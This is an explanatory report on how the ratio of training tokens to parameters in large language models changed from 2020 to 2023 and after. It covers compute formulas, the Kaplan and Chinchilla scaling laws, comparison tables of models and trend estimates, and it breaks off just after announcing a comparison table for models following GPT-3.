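# Training tokens and parameter counts in large language models, 2020 to 2023

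## What are parameters, training tokens and training compute?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Before training, its developers choose the size of the network, measured in parameters, and the amount of text it will process, measured in tokens. The balance between the two changed greatly from 2020 to 2023. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of models from Meta, the smallest of which, Llama 2-7B, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. Llama 2-7B is 25 times smaller than GPT-3 but processed nearly seven times as much text. It was trained on about 286 tokens per parameter, compared with about 1.7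 for GPT-3.

Parameters and training tokens affect training compute in the same way, so a developer with a limited compute budget can increase one only by reducing the other. The balance between them affects how well the model predicts text and how much it costs to run.

### Parameters, tokens and loss

A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers that a network learns. GPT-3 and Llama 2 are both transformers, a type of network that turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. Nearly all the parameters are in the matrices that the layers multiply these lists by. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) approximates the number of parameters in these matrices as 12 times the number of layers times the square of the list's length. GPT-3 has 96 layers and lists of 12,288 numbers, which gives 173.9 billion.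 Embeddings, the tables that convert tokens and their positions into lists, add about 0.6 billion. The total is 174.6 billion, which OpenAI rounded to 175 billion.

Embeddings make up a very small share of GPT-3's parameters, but about a third of the total in the smallest model of the same family, which has 125 million parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of their parameter counts. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper usually called Chinchilla after the model it introduced, includes them. N stands for the full parameter count, including embeddings, unless a source counts differently.

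A token is a word or a piece of a word. Before training begins, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and their 16.2 billion words of web text became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 and splits every number into single digits, so the same text can yield a different count. For this reason, *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) measures text in bytes and treats bytes per token as a separate variable. Ratios of tokens to parameters are therefore only roughly comparable between model families, though differences between tokenizers are far too small to explain a gap between 1.7 and 286 tokens per parameter.

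The number of training tokens, D, is the number of tokens a model processes in training, including repeats. It can differ from the size of the dataset. GPT-3's developers assembled about 500 billion tokens but trained the model on 300 billion, sampling some sources more heavily than others. One full pass over a dataset is an epoch, and GPT-3 trained for 3.4 epochs on Wikipedia and 0.44 epochs on the filtered web pages.

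All these counts refer to pre-training, the main stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Developers usually follow it with shorter stages that teach the model to hold a conversation or follow instructions. Meta made Llama 2-Chat from Llama 2 this way, and the 2 trillion tokens counted for Llama 2 exclude those later stages.

Loss measures how well a model predicts the next token, and lower is better. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If that probability was one half, the loss is 0.69; if it was one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6. Researchers report the average loss over a large sample of text. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,257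 tokens would have a loss of 10.8. Small differences matter at low losses, since a drop of 0.1 means that the model gives the right token a probability about 10 per cent higher on (geometric) average.

Loss seems to be a fairly good stand-in for what users care about, which is whether a model can answer questions or write a working program. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters and found that their average score over a broad set of benchmarks followed their loss closely. The relationship was weaker within individual task categories, partly because the smaller models did little better than chance on many of them.

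### What training and inference cost

Training compute, written C, is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A simple formula gives a good estimate of it:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 comes from counting the operations per parameter for a single token. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, the network multiplies each parameter by one incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. That is two operations per parameter, or 2N for the token.

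Training then requires a backward pass. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and works back from the last layer to the first, calculating how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss. At every layer it calculates two sets of derivatives. It uses the derivatives with respect to the layer's parameters to adjust those parameters, and the derivatives with respect to the layer's inputs to continue the calculation in the layer below. Each set takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes about 4N operations per token. The two passes together take about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D tokens.

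Kaplan and colleagues set out this estimate in 2020, and it is still used. Meta's *CWM* (2025), a report on a model for writing code, derives the same 6N, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also counts two operations per parameter in the forward pass.

For GPT-3, the calculation is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ operations. Brown and colleagues give 3.14 × 10²³ because they use the unrounded count of 174.6 billion parameters. A machine performing a million billion operations per second would need about ten years to do this. For Llama 2-7B, the calculation is 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²² operations, a little over a quarter of GPT-3's total, although it was trained on almost seven times as many tokens.

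Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. The model is not learning, so there is no backward pass, and each token in the request or the reply takes about 2N operations. That comes to 350 billion operations per token for GPT-3 and 14 billion for Llama 2-7B. The number of training tokens does not affect this figure, so a model trained on 2 trillion tokens takes no more compute to run than one of the same size trained on 200 billion.

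Both formulas omit some computation, mainly part of attention, the step in which a transformer relates each token to the ones before it. The omitted part of attention uses no parameters and grows with the length of the text being processed. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, it adds at most 1.4 per cent to the computation in GPT-3's forward pass, since GPT-3 handles at most 2,048 tokens at a time. In a network of GPT-3's width, it would equal the 2N term at around 147,000 tokens. The approximation is therefore more accurate for the models of 2020 to 2023, most of which processed a few thousand tokens at once, than for later models built for very long documents.

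Hoffmann and colleagues tested the formula 6ND against a full count of operations for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The full count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. The match was worse for Gopher, DeepMind's model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. For Gopher, 6ND gives 5.0 × 10²³ operations, compared with 5.76 × 10²³ in an earlier DeepMind estimate and 6.3 × 10²³ in the count by Hoffmann and colleagues. An error of about a quarter does not matter when comparing models trained on 1.7 and 286 tokens per parameter, but it is too large for the formula to confirm a claimed 10 per cent saving in compute.

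### Models that use only some of their parameters

GPT-3 and Llama 2 are dense models, which means that they use all their parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some. Mixtral 8x7B, which Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, introduced for the French company Mistral, has eight alternative blocks, or experts, in each layer. A small routing network picks two of them for each token and combines their outputs. The model has 47 billion parameters altogether, of which 13 billion are active for any one token. (The total is less than eight times seven because the experts share the rest of each layer.)

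The number of operations in a mixture-of-experts model depends on the active parameters, so N in the formulas 6ND and 2N must be the active count, while the memory needed to hold the model depends on the total. Such a model therefore has two ratios of tokens to parameters, which can differ greatly. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and 17 trillion training tokens. That is about 43 tokens per parameter by the total count and about 1,300 by the active count. DeepSeek's largest model of 2026 is similarly sparse, with 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters active, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). A ratio for a recent model is hard to interpret without knowing which count it uses. Dense models have only one count. In this report, tokens per parameter refers to the total count unless the text specifies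 active parameters.

### One budget, one choice

Developers often know their training budget in advance. As Hoffmann and colleagues point out, they know how many chips they have and for how long, and they can usually afford to train a very large model only once. Suppose, then, that C is fixed. Because C = 6ND, choosing the number of parameters also settles the number of tokens. The developer has one free choice, and a convenient way to express it is the ratio r = D/N, the number of tokens per parameter. Putting D = rN into the formula gives C = 6rN², and from there

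N = √(C / 6r) and D = √(Cr / 6)

The table applies this to GPT-3's budget of 3.15 × 10²³ operations.

| Tokens per parameter (r) | Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Operations per token at inference (2N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 229 billion | 229 billion | 458 billion |
| 20 | 51 billion | 1.02 trillion | 102 billion |
| 200 | 16 billion | 3.24 trillion | 32 billion |

All three models take the same amount of compute to train. Because of the square roots, raising r a hundredfold with compute fixed shrinks the model only to a tenth of its size and increases the number of training tokens only tenfold. For the same reason, a developer who keeps r constant and has ten times as much compute will train a model about 3.2 times as large on about 3.2 times as many tokens.

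GPT-3, at 1.7 tokens per parameter, lies near the top row. With a fixed compute budget, a very small network has too little capacity to make full use of the text, and a very large one uses up the budget while it could still learn much more. The ratio with the lowest loss lies somewhere between these extremes. Researchers call it compute-optimal, and they can find it only through experiments, not arithmetic. The Chinchilla study put it at about 20 tokens per parameter.

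### Two different goals

"Optimal" here means only that N and D give the lowest loss when 6ND equals a fixed budget. Hoffmann and colleagues did not account for what happens after training. In *LLaMA*, the paper on Meta's first models of that name, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) objected that this approach "disregards the *inference* budget", which becomes critical when a developer serves a model at scale.

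Sardana and colleagues wrote down the alternative. They fix the loss that the model has to reach, suppose that it will process S tokens for its users over its lifetime, and look for the N and D that minimise

6ND + 2NS

They call this the "converse" of the Chinchilla problem, since it holds quality fixed and minimises compute. If a split between parameters and training tokens gives the lowest loss for a training budget, it also reaches that loss with the least training compute, so the two problems have the same solution when S is zero. The solutions differ when S is larger because the second term contains N but not D. A training token uses compute only during training, while an additional parameter also uses compute for every token the model serves. The larger S is, the more compute a developer saves by making the model smaller and training it on more text to make up the lost quality.

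Inference uses as much compute as training once the model has processed three times as many tokens in use as it was trained on. GPT-3 would reach that point after 900 billion tokens, which would take 300 days at 3 billion tokens a day. The financial costs become equal sooner, because inference uses chips less efficiently. Sardana and colleagues note that chips typically achieve 40 to 60 per cent of their peak speed in training but can fall to about 1 per cent at inference, because a model generates its reply one token at a time.

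A model with fewer tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal is undertrained, and raising the ratio serves both goals. Moving from the first row of the table to the second lowers the loss, if the Chinchilla study is right, and also cuts the compute per token at inference by a factor of four and a half. Past the compute-optimal ratio, a model is overtrained and the goals conflict. The model in the third row needs about a third as much compute per token at inference as the one in the second, but its loss is higher, and matching the second model's loss at that size would take more training compute. Developers usually overtrain models on purpose. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), for example, describes Meta's smaller models as "effectively trading training compute for inference efficiency".

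Whether the trade reduces total compute depends on S, which a developer has to estimate before training starts, while choosing N and D. If few people then use the model, the extra training compute will exceed the compute saved at inference.

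## How did tokens per parameter change from 2020 to 2023?

From GPT-3 in May 2020 to mid-2022, developers trained most of the largest language models on 0.5 to 3 tokens per parameter. The largest models with published figures in 2023 had 19 to 42 tokens per parameter. Much smaller models, with about 7 billion parameters, started at around 45 and reached 286 with Llama 2-7B in July 2023.

The table lists twenty models in order of release. Compute is estimated as 6ND in every row, so it can differ a little from the developer's own total.

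| Model | Developer | Release | Parameters, N (billions) | Training tokens, D (billions) | Tokens per parameter | Compute (10²³ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 | 300 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | Aug 2021 | 178 | 300 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| MT-NLG | Microsoft, Nvidia | Oct 2021 | 530 | 270 | 0.5 | 8.6 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | Dec 2021 | 280 | 300 | 1.1 | 5.0 |
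| LaMDA | Google | Jan 2022 | 137 | 168 to 768 | 1.2 to 5.6 | 1.4 to 6.3 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | Mar 2022 | 70 | 1,400 | 20 | 5.9 |
| PaLM | Google | Apr 2022 | 540 | 780 | 1.4 | 25 |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 175 | 180 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| BLOOM | BigScience | Jul 2022 | 176 | 366 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University | Aug 2022 | 130 | 400 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| LLaMA-7B | Meta | Feb 2023 | 7 | 1,000 | 143 | 0.4 |
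| LLaMA-65B | Meta | Feb 2023 | 65 | 1,400 | 22 | 5.5 |
| Falcon-40B | Technology Innovation Institute | Mar 2023 | 40 | 1,000 | 25 | 2.4 |
| Llama 2-7B | Meta | Jul 2023 | 7 | 2,000 | 286 | 0.8 |
| Llama 2-70B | Meta | Jul 2023 | 70 | 2,000 | 29 | 8.4 |
| Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute | Sep 2023 | 180 | 3,500 | 19 | 38 |
| Skywork-13B | Kunlun | Oct 2023 | 13 | 3,180 | 245 | 2.5 |
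| Yi-34B | 01.AI | Nov 2023 | 34 | 3,100 | 91 | 6.3 |
| Nemotron-3-8B | Nvidia | Nov 2023 | 8 | 3,800 | 475 | 1.8 |
| Qwen-72B | Alibaba | Nov 2023 | 72 | 3,000 | 42 | 13 |

The counts for GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla, PaLM, OPT and both generations of Llama come from their developers. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reports that Gopher was trained on 300 billion tokens. The figures for Jurassic-1 and MT-NLG come from a list in the Chinchilla paper by Hoffmann and colleagues. The counts for BLOOM and later models, except Llama, come from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models.

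An independent calculation supports the 270 billion tokens listed for MT-NLG. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) gives the size of each of the fifteen training datasets and the number of epochs the model trained on it. Multiplying each dataset's size by its number of epochs and adding the results gives 271 billion tokens.

The table's figure of 180 billion tokens for OPT is the size of its dataset, so the model processed more if Meta used any of the text twice. If OPT trained on as many tokens as GPT-3, its ratio would also be 1.7 tokens per parameter. For BLOOM, Epoch AI gives a slightly higher ratio than the table, 2.15, because it adds 13 billion tokens of later fine-tuning to the 366 billion of pre-training.

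Models with low ratios of tokens to parameters kept appearing for about five months after the Chinchilla paper of March 2022. PaLM came out within days of that paper and had taken about 60 days to train, so Google must have chosen PaLM's size before the paper was published.

### LaMDA's token count

The table gives a range for LaMDA, Google's conversational model, because the published figures conflict. Hoffmann and colleagues report 168 billion training tokens, but the training details in Google's own paper, *LaMDA* (2022), imply 432 billion, or 3.2 per parameter. Google ran 1,024 chips for 57.7 days at 56.5 per cent of their peak speed of 123 trillion operations per second, which comes to 3.55 × 10²³ operations. Dividing that by six times the model's 137 billion parameters gives the higher token count.

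*LaMDA* reports 3 million training steps on batches of 256,000 tokens, which gives the highest of the three estimates, 768 billion tokens, or 5.6 per parameter. Training on that many tokens would have taken about 6.3 × 10²³ operations, nearly twice what Google reported, while training on 168 billion would have taken only about two-fifths of the reported compute. Smaller batches during part of the run could explain some of the gap (DeepMind doubled Gopher's batch size partway through training), but the published numbers aren't enough to tell. The estimate based on compute is probably the best of the three, since it relies on the chips and the time that Google used.

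LaMDA falls far below 20 tokens per parameter on any of these counts. Its dataset held 2.81 trillion tokens, or 20.5 per parameter, but the model processed only part of it, so using the dataset's size would make LaMDA's ratio look like Chinchilla's. The same mistake would raise Gopher's ratio from 1.1 to 8.4, since Rae and colleagues assembled about 2.35 trillion tokens and used 12.8 per cent of them. Listing dataset size instead of tokens processed can therefore misstate the ratio severalfold.

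### Flagship models and small models

The table shows two separate changes. One is that tokens per parameter rose in flagships, meaning the largest model a developer trained at a given time. Excluding Chinchilla, the flagships of 2020 to 2022 had between 0.5 and about 3 tokens per parameter, or perhaps up to 5.6 if the highest count for LaMDA is right. The 2023 flagships had 19 to 42.

Llama 2-70B has 40% as many parameters as GPT-3 and was trained on 6.7 times as many tokens, so its ratio of tokens to parameters is nearly 17 times as high. On a logarithmic scale, the additional text accounts for about two-thirds of that rise and the lower parameter count for one-third. Falcon-180B is slightly larger than GPT-3 but reached a ratio similar to Llama 2-70B's because it was trained on almost twelve times as much text as GPT-3.

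Small models had high ratios before 2023 too, although the table includes none from those years. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, each on 300 billion tokens. The version with 13 billion parameters therefore had 23 tokens per parameter in 2020, already more than Chinchilla, and the smallest, with 125 million parameters, had 2,400. DeepMind also trained five smaller versions of Gopher on 300 billion tokens each, and the smallest, with 44 million parameters, had about 6,800 tokens per parameter.

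A fairer test holds size roughly constant. Among models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, the ratio rose as follows:

| Model | Release | Training tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 6.7B | May 2020 | 300 | 45 |
| GPT-J (EleutherAI) | Jun 2021 | about 400 | about 67 |
| Gopher 7.1B | Dec 2021 | 300 | 42 |
| LLaMA-7B | Feb 2023 | 1,000 | 143 |
| Llama 2-7B | Jul 2023 | 2,000 | 286 |
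| Nemotron-3-8B | Nov 2023 | 3,800 | 475 |

Tokens per parameter rose a little over sixfold from GPT-3 6.7B to Llama 2-7B, entirely because of more training text, and seventeenfold from GPT-3 175B to Llama 2-70B. Small models were already well above 20 tokens per parameter and ended far above it, while flagship models rose from far below 20 to about 20 or somewhat higher.

The use of small models also changed. OpenAI trained models in a range of sizes partly to test whether loss falls smoothly as models grow, and a fair test requires training every size on the same amount of text. By 2023, developers were releasing 7-billion-parameter models for people to use and training them for much longer.

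Before GPT-3, high ratios of tokens to parameters were common even among the largest models. Google's T5-11B, released in October 2019, has 11 billion parameters and processed about a trillion tokens, or about 91 per parameter. Google's BERT-Large, from 2018, had a ratio of about 700, and RoBERTa-Large, a later model of the same size, had about 5,600. OpenAI described GPT-3 as part of a move towards much larger models trained on far fewer tokens than was typical. The low ratios of 2020 to 2022 departed from earlier practice, and the later shift to higher ratios was partly a return to it.

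The older models are not strictly comparable with GPT-3, though. They learned by filling in missing words, whereas GPT-3 learned by predicting the next token, and BERT's training repeated a small dataset dozens of times. T5 also divides its parameters between a part that reads the input and a part that writes the output. Each token uses only about half of the parameters, so T5-11B's ratio would be about 180 if only those were counted.

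### Models with similar training budgets

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the leading language models has also grown fivefold a year since 2020. Developers may have trained on more text in 2023 only because they had more compute. The table can be used to test this explanation, because it includes several models from both periods that used similar amounts of compute, between 3 × 10²³ and about 8 × 10²³ operations.

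The last column below shows how large each model would have been if its developer had spent the same budget at GPT-3's ratio.

| Model | Release | Compute (10²³ FLOP) | Tokens per parameter | Actual parameters (billions) | Parameters at GPT-3's ratio (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-130B | 2022 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 130 | 174 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 175 | 175 |
| BLOOM | 2022 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 176 | 194 |
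| LLaMA-65B | 2023 | 5.5 | 22 | 65 | 230 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 5.9 | 20 | 70 | 239 |
| Yi-34B | 2023 | 6.3 | 91 | 34 | 248 |
| Llama 2-70B | 2023 | 8.4 | 29 | 70 | 286 |

Training compute varies by a factor of less than three across these seven models, while tokens per parameter vary by a factor of more than fifty. More compute could account for only a small part of that difference. If OpenAI had trained GPT-3 at the same size with as much compute as Llama 2-70B used, it would have processed 800 billion tokens, or 4.6 per parameter. Reaching Llama 2-70B's ratio of 29 with that much compute requires a smaller model.

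MT-NLG and Llama 2-70B used almost the same amount of compute, 8.6 and 8.4 × 10²³ operations. Microsoft and Nvidia trained MT-NLG's 530 billion parameters on 270 billion tokens, while Meta trained Llama 2-70B's 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, about 56 times as many tokens per parameter. Gopher and Chinchilla are an even closer comparison, since DeepMind built both and deliberately trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher.

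More compute did not reliably bring more tokens per parameter. PaLM used eight times as much compute as GPT-3 but had slightly fewer tokens per parameter, while Llama 2-7B used about a quarter as much as GPT-3 and had 286. Compute did limit what was possible, since GPT-3's compute would not have been enough to train a model the size of Falcon-180B on 3.5 trillion tokens. But developers in 2023 were dividing their compute differently between parameters and tokens, whatever the amount.

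### Repeated tokens and different tokenizers

Repetition is one of two measurement problems that could distort these comparisons, since a developer can reach a high ratio by using the same documents many times. Counting only distinct tokens makes the rise up to 2023 slightly larger, because the early flagship models repeated more of their text than some of the later ones. OpenAI's figures for each source imply that about 240 billion of the 300 billion tokens GPT-3 processed were distinct. For MT-NLG, the list from Smith and colleagues implies about 200 billion of 271 billion, with one collection of web pages used 3.6 times.

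Epoch AI estimates that LLaMA-65B was trained for about 1.09 passes over its data, and that Skywork-13B was trained on 53 per cent of a 6-trillion-token dataset. Counting each token once would lower GPT-3's ratio of tokens to parameters from 1.7 to about 1.4, and LLaMA-65B's from 22 to about 21. Developers do not always publish the number of passes. For Qwen-72B, for example, Epoch AI's database assumes one pass.

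Tokenizers matter a little more. LaMDA's 1.56 trillion words became 2.81 trillion tokens, or 1.8 tokens per word, compared with 1.4 in the web text that OpenAI used for its scaling study. Part of the difference comes from the code and several languages in LaMDA's training data. Rae and colleagues note that Jurassic-1 has a larger vocabulary than GPT-3, which generally means longer tokens. Both models processed 300 billion tokens, so Jurassic-1 probably processed more text.

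Even a rough conversion from tokens to words is uncertain for models trained in several languages. GLM-130B processed 200 billion tokens of English and 200 billion of Chinese. In its notes on Skywork-13B, another bilingual model, Epoch AI assumes 0.75 words per token for English and one for Chinese. Such differences could change a model's ratio of tokens to parameters by about a third. That is enough to reverse the order of Llama 2-70B, at 29 tokens per parameter, and Falcon-40B, at 25, but not to affect the overall rise.

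### GPT-4 and PaLM 2

The table also leaves out two of the most important models of 2023, because OpenAI and Google never published their sizes. Press reports in May 2023 put PaLM 2, Google's successor to PaLM, at 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion training tokens. If those figures are right, PaLM 2 had about 11 tokens per parameter, compared with 1.4 for PaLM thirteen months earlier, and took about 7.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. It would have been smaller than PaLM but trained on more than four times as much text, the same pattern as in the open models. Its ratio would still have been about half of Chinchilla's.

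GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a widely repeated estimate for its parameter count but not for its training tokens. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) puts the parameter count at 1.8 trillion, ten times that of GPT-3. At 20 tokens per parameter, GPT-4 would have needed 36 trillion training tokens, nearly ten times the largest count in the table, so its ratio by total parameters was probably well below 20. If GPT-4 is a mixture-of-experts model, as many people believe, its ratio by active parameters would be higher, but calculating it would require the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens.

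The leading closed models seem to have shrunk after GPT-4. Erdil inferred the size of its successor, GPT-4o, from OpenAI's serving speed and prices. In late 2024 OpenAI was serving GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second per user and charging 10 dollars per million output tokens, compared with 60 dollars for the original GPT-4. Using a model of what it costs to run networks of different sizes, Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters, about an eighth as many as GPT-4. The estimate depends on OpenAI's unknown profit margin, and Erdil allows for an error of a factor of two either way. It also covers only the parameter count. If GPT-4o cost at least as much to train as GPT-4, its ratio of tokens to parameters would be higher, but nobody outside OpenAI can work out by how much.

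### Epoch AI's estimate of the trend

In August 2025, Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman estimated that the ratio of training data to active parameters in open-weight models, which anyone can download, had grown by a factor of 3.1 each year since 2022. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises the result and adds that recent models had about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio, which would be around 400 tokens per active parameter.

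The estimate comes from a table of 37 models released between March 2022 and July 2025, 33 of which have enough information to calculate a ratio. The table starts with Chinchilla, whose weights DeepMind never released, and ends with LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B. Most of the models are general-purpose, but three (InCoder, StarCoder and CodeT5+) are for writing code and one (NLLB) is for translation. Epoch AI guessed some of the token counts. It derived NLLB's from 18 billion pairs of sentences, assuming 20 words each, and it labels the count for xAI's Grok-1 as speculative.

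A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the 33 ratios rises by a factor of 3.1 a year, the same as the published estimate. The result is sensitive to two choices, as refitting the line shows:

| Models included | Growth per year, active parameters | Growth per year, total parameters |
|---|---|---|
| All 33 | 3.1 times | 2.3 times |
| Without BLOOM and GLM-130B | 2.4 times | 1.8 times |

The choice between total and active parameters matters so much because mixture-of-experts models became common towards the end of the period. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or 22 per total parameter and 400 per active parameter. Kimi K2, from another Chinese company, Moonshot, was trained on 15.5 tokens per total parameter and 484 per active parameter. Counted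 by total parameters, both models have ratios typical of 2023 flagship models.

Epoch AI had a good reason to use the active count, which is the right one for estimating training compute. It is less suitable for measuring how far a model exceeds the Chinchilla ratio, because DeepMind estimated that ratio from dense models.

BLOOM and GLM-130B have so much influence because they come near the start of the series and are the only models with an active ratio below 10. They are examples of how developers trained flagships in 2022, so leaving them out would hide part of the change. But two models are weak evidence about a whole year, especially when the list omits OPT-175B, another open-weight flagship with a low ratio.

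The trend also depends on which small models are on the list. It includes Llama 2-7B but not LLaMA-7B, and has no model with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters. Adding the smallest versions of recent model families would push the trend up sharply. According to the *synthetic pretraining tracker*, a public list of open-weight models last updated in February 2026, Alibaba trained every Qwen 3 model on 36 trillion tokens. The smallest has 0.6 billion parameters, which works out to 60,000 tokens per parameter.

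All four growth rates in the table show a substantial increase, but individual models vary very widely around the trend. Between September and November 2023 alone, tokens per parameter ranged from 19 for Falcon-180B to 475 for Nemotron-3-8B, a bigger difference than two years of growth at 3.1 times a year would produce. The rate is an average over a changing mix of models, so it is a poor guide to what any one developer would do next.

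### The newest open models

Flagship open-weight models released in 2026 still show the split between the two counts. The figures below for Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 come from the *synthetic pretraining tracker*, and the rest are the published figures for each model.

| Model | Release | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Tokens per parameter, total | Tokens per parameter, active |
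|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | Jan 2026 | about 1,000 | 32 | 30.5 | about 30 | 953 |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu AI) | Feb 2026 | 744 | 40 | 28.5 | 38 | 713 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | Jun 2026 | 550 | 55 | 20 | 36 | 364 |
| LongCat-2.0 (Meituan) | Jun 2026 | 1,600 | 48 | 35 | 22 | 729 |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines Lab) | Jul 2026 | 975 | 41 | 45 | 46 | 1,098 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | Aug 2026 | 1,600 | 49 | 32 | 20 | 653 |

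By the total count, these models have 20 to 46 tokens per parameter, almost the same range as the flagships of 2023. Their developers used about ten times as much text as Alibaba did for Qwen-72B, but they also built networks with roughly eight to twenty times as many parameters. By the active count, the ratio is between 364 and about 1,100. (Kimi K2.5's total includes images as well as text, since Moonshot made it by training Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of both kinds.)

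Among dense models, whose total and active parameter counts are the same, most of the rise at about 70 billion parameters came after 2023. Meta's Llama 2-70B (July 2023) was trained on 29 tokens per parameter, Llama 3-70B (April 2024) on 214, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B (September 2024) on 248. Only small models had previously reached ratios as high as the last two. Meta's largest dense model, Llama 3.1-405B, was trained on 39 tokens per parameter.

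As of late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have not published parameter or token counts for their most capable models, so nobody outside those companies can say whether their tokens per parameter have changed in the same way.

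## Why were the models of 2020 and 2021 so large and trained on so few tokens?

In January 2020, four months before GPT-3, OpenAI researchers published a scaling law which implied that most of any increase in training compute should go toward a larger model and very little toward more text. OpenAI used the law to plan GPT-3, and other developers then copied much of GPT-3's design, including its 300 billion training tokens. The developers' own papers support most of this account. Better methods of splitting models across chips and the prestige of a high parameter count probably contributed too, but the evidence for them is less direct.

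### The experiments behind the scaling law

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The smallest model had 768 parameters and the largest had 1.5 billion, not counting embeddings. Most runs followed the same schedule of 250,000 parameter updates, each using a batch of about 524,000 tokens. A full run therefore processed 131 billion tokens, or nearly six passes over the largest dataset. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, rose during the first 3,000 updates and then fell gradually to zero.

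The researchers tracked the loss throughout each run. For any amount of compute, they could look up the loss each model had reached by the time it had used that much, and see which size was best. By that point a small model would have processed many tokens and a large one only a few. Repeating the comparison for many budgets showed how the best size grows with compute:

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

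By these exponents, a developer with ten times as much compute should train a model with 5.4 times as many parameters on 1.9 times as many tokens. (Hoffmann and colleagues give the factors as 5.5 and 1.8.) The number of tokens per parameter therefore falls to about a third with every tenfold increase in compute.

An appendix gives the best number of parameters as 1.3 billion × C^0.73, where C is compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, or a million billion operations per second for a day. With one petaflop/s-day, the best model has 1.3 billion parameters and can be trained on 11 billion tokens, or 8.5 per parameter. With a thousand, it has about 200 billion parameters and can be trained on 72 billion tokens, or 0.36 per parameter.

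### The case for stopping early

Larger models learned more from each token. A very large model needed almost 100 times fewer tokens than the smallest one to reach the same loss. Each token takes more compute to process in a larger model, but over much of the range of model sizes, larger models needed so many fewer tokens that they used less compute in total.

Each model also learned quickly at first and then more and more slowly, as its loss approached the lowest level that a model of its size could reach. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the loss with a sum of two terms:

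L = (N_c / N)^0.077 + (S_c / S)^0.76

Here S is the number of updates, adjusted for batch size, and N_c and S_c are constants. The first term is the loss the model would reach with unlimited training, and the second is the loss that further training could still remove. With compute fixed, adding parameters lowers the first term but leaves compute for fewer updates, which raises the second. The total is lowest when the second term is 0.077/0.76 of the first, or about 10 per cent.

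A developer should therefore stop training while the loss is still about 10 per cent above the level it would eventually reach. Kaplan and colleagues assumed that researchers usually continued to within about 2 per cent. By their formula, a model stopped at 10 per cent reaches the same loss as one stopped at 2 per cent with 2.7 times as many parameters, about an eighth as many updates and 65 per cent less compute. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data".

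Kaplan and colleagues also listed several weaknesses. They had no theory to explain the laws, and they had not tried higher learning rates for runs that stopped early. Hoffmann and colleagues later traced part of the error in the exponents to using a single learning-rate schedule. The laws also contradicted each other at large scales, because compute-efficient training used so little additional text that its predicted loss eventually fell below what the law for dataset size allowed for that amount of text. Kaplan and colleagues expected their predictions to fail by about 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, though they thought this estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which is within that margin.

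### GPT-3 was smaller than the formula implied

For 3,640 petaflop/s-days, the formula gives a model with 517 billion parameters, which would have left enough compute for about 100 billion tokens, or 0.2 per parameter. GPT-3 has about a third as many parameters and processed three times as many tokens. The table makes the same comparison for the three large models that followed GPT-3.

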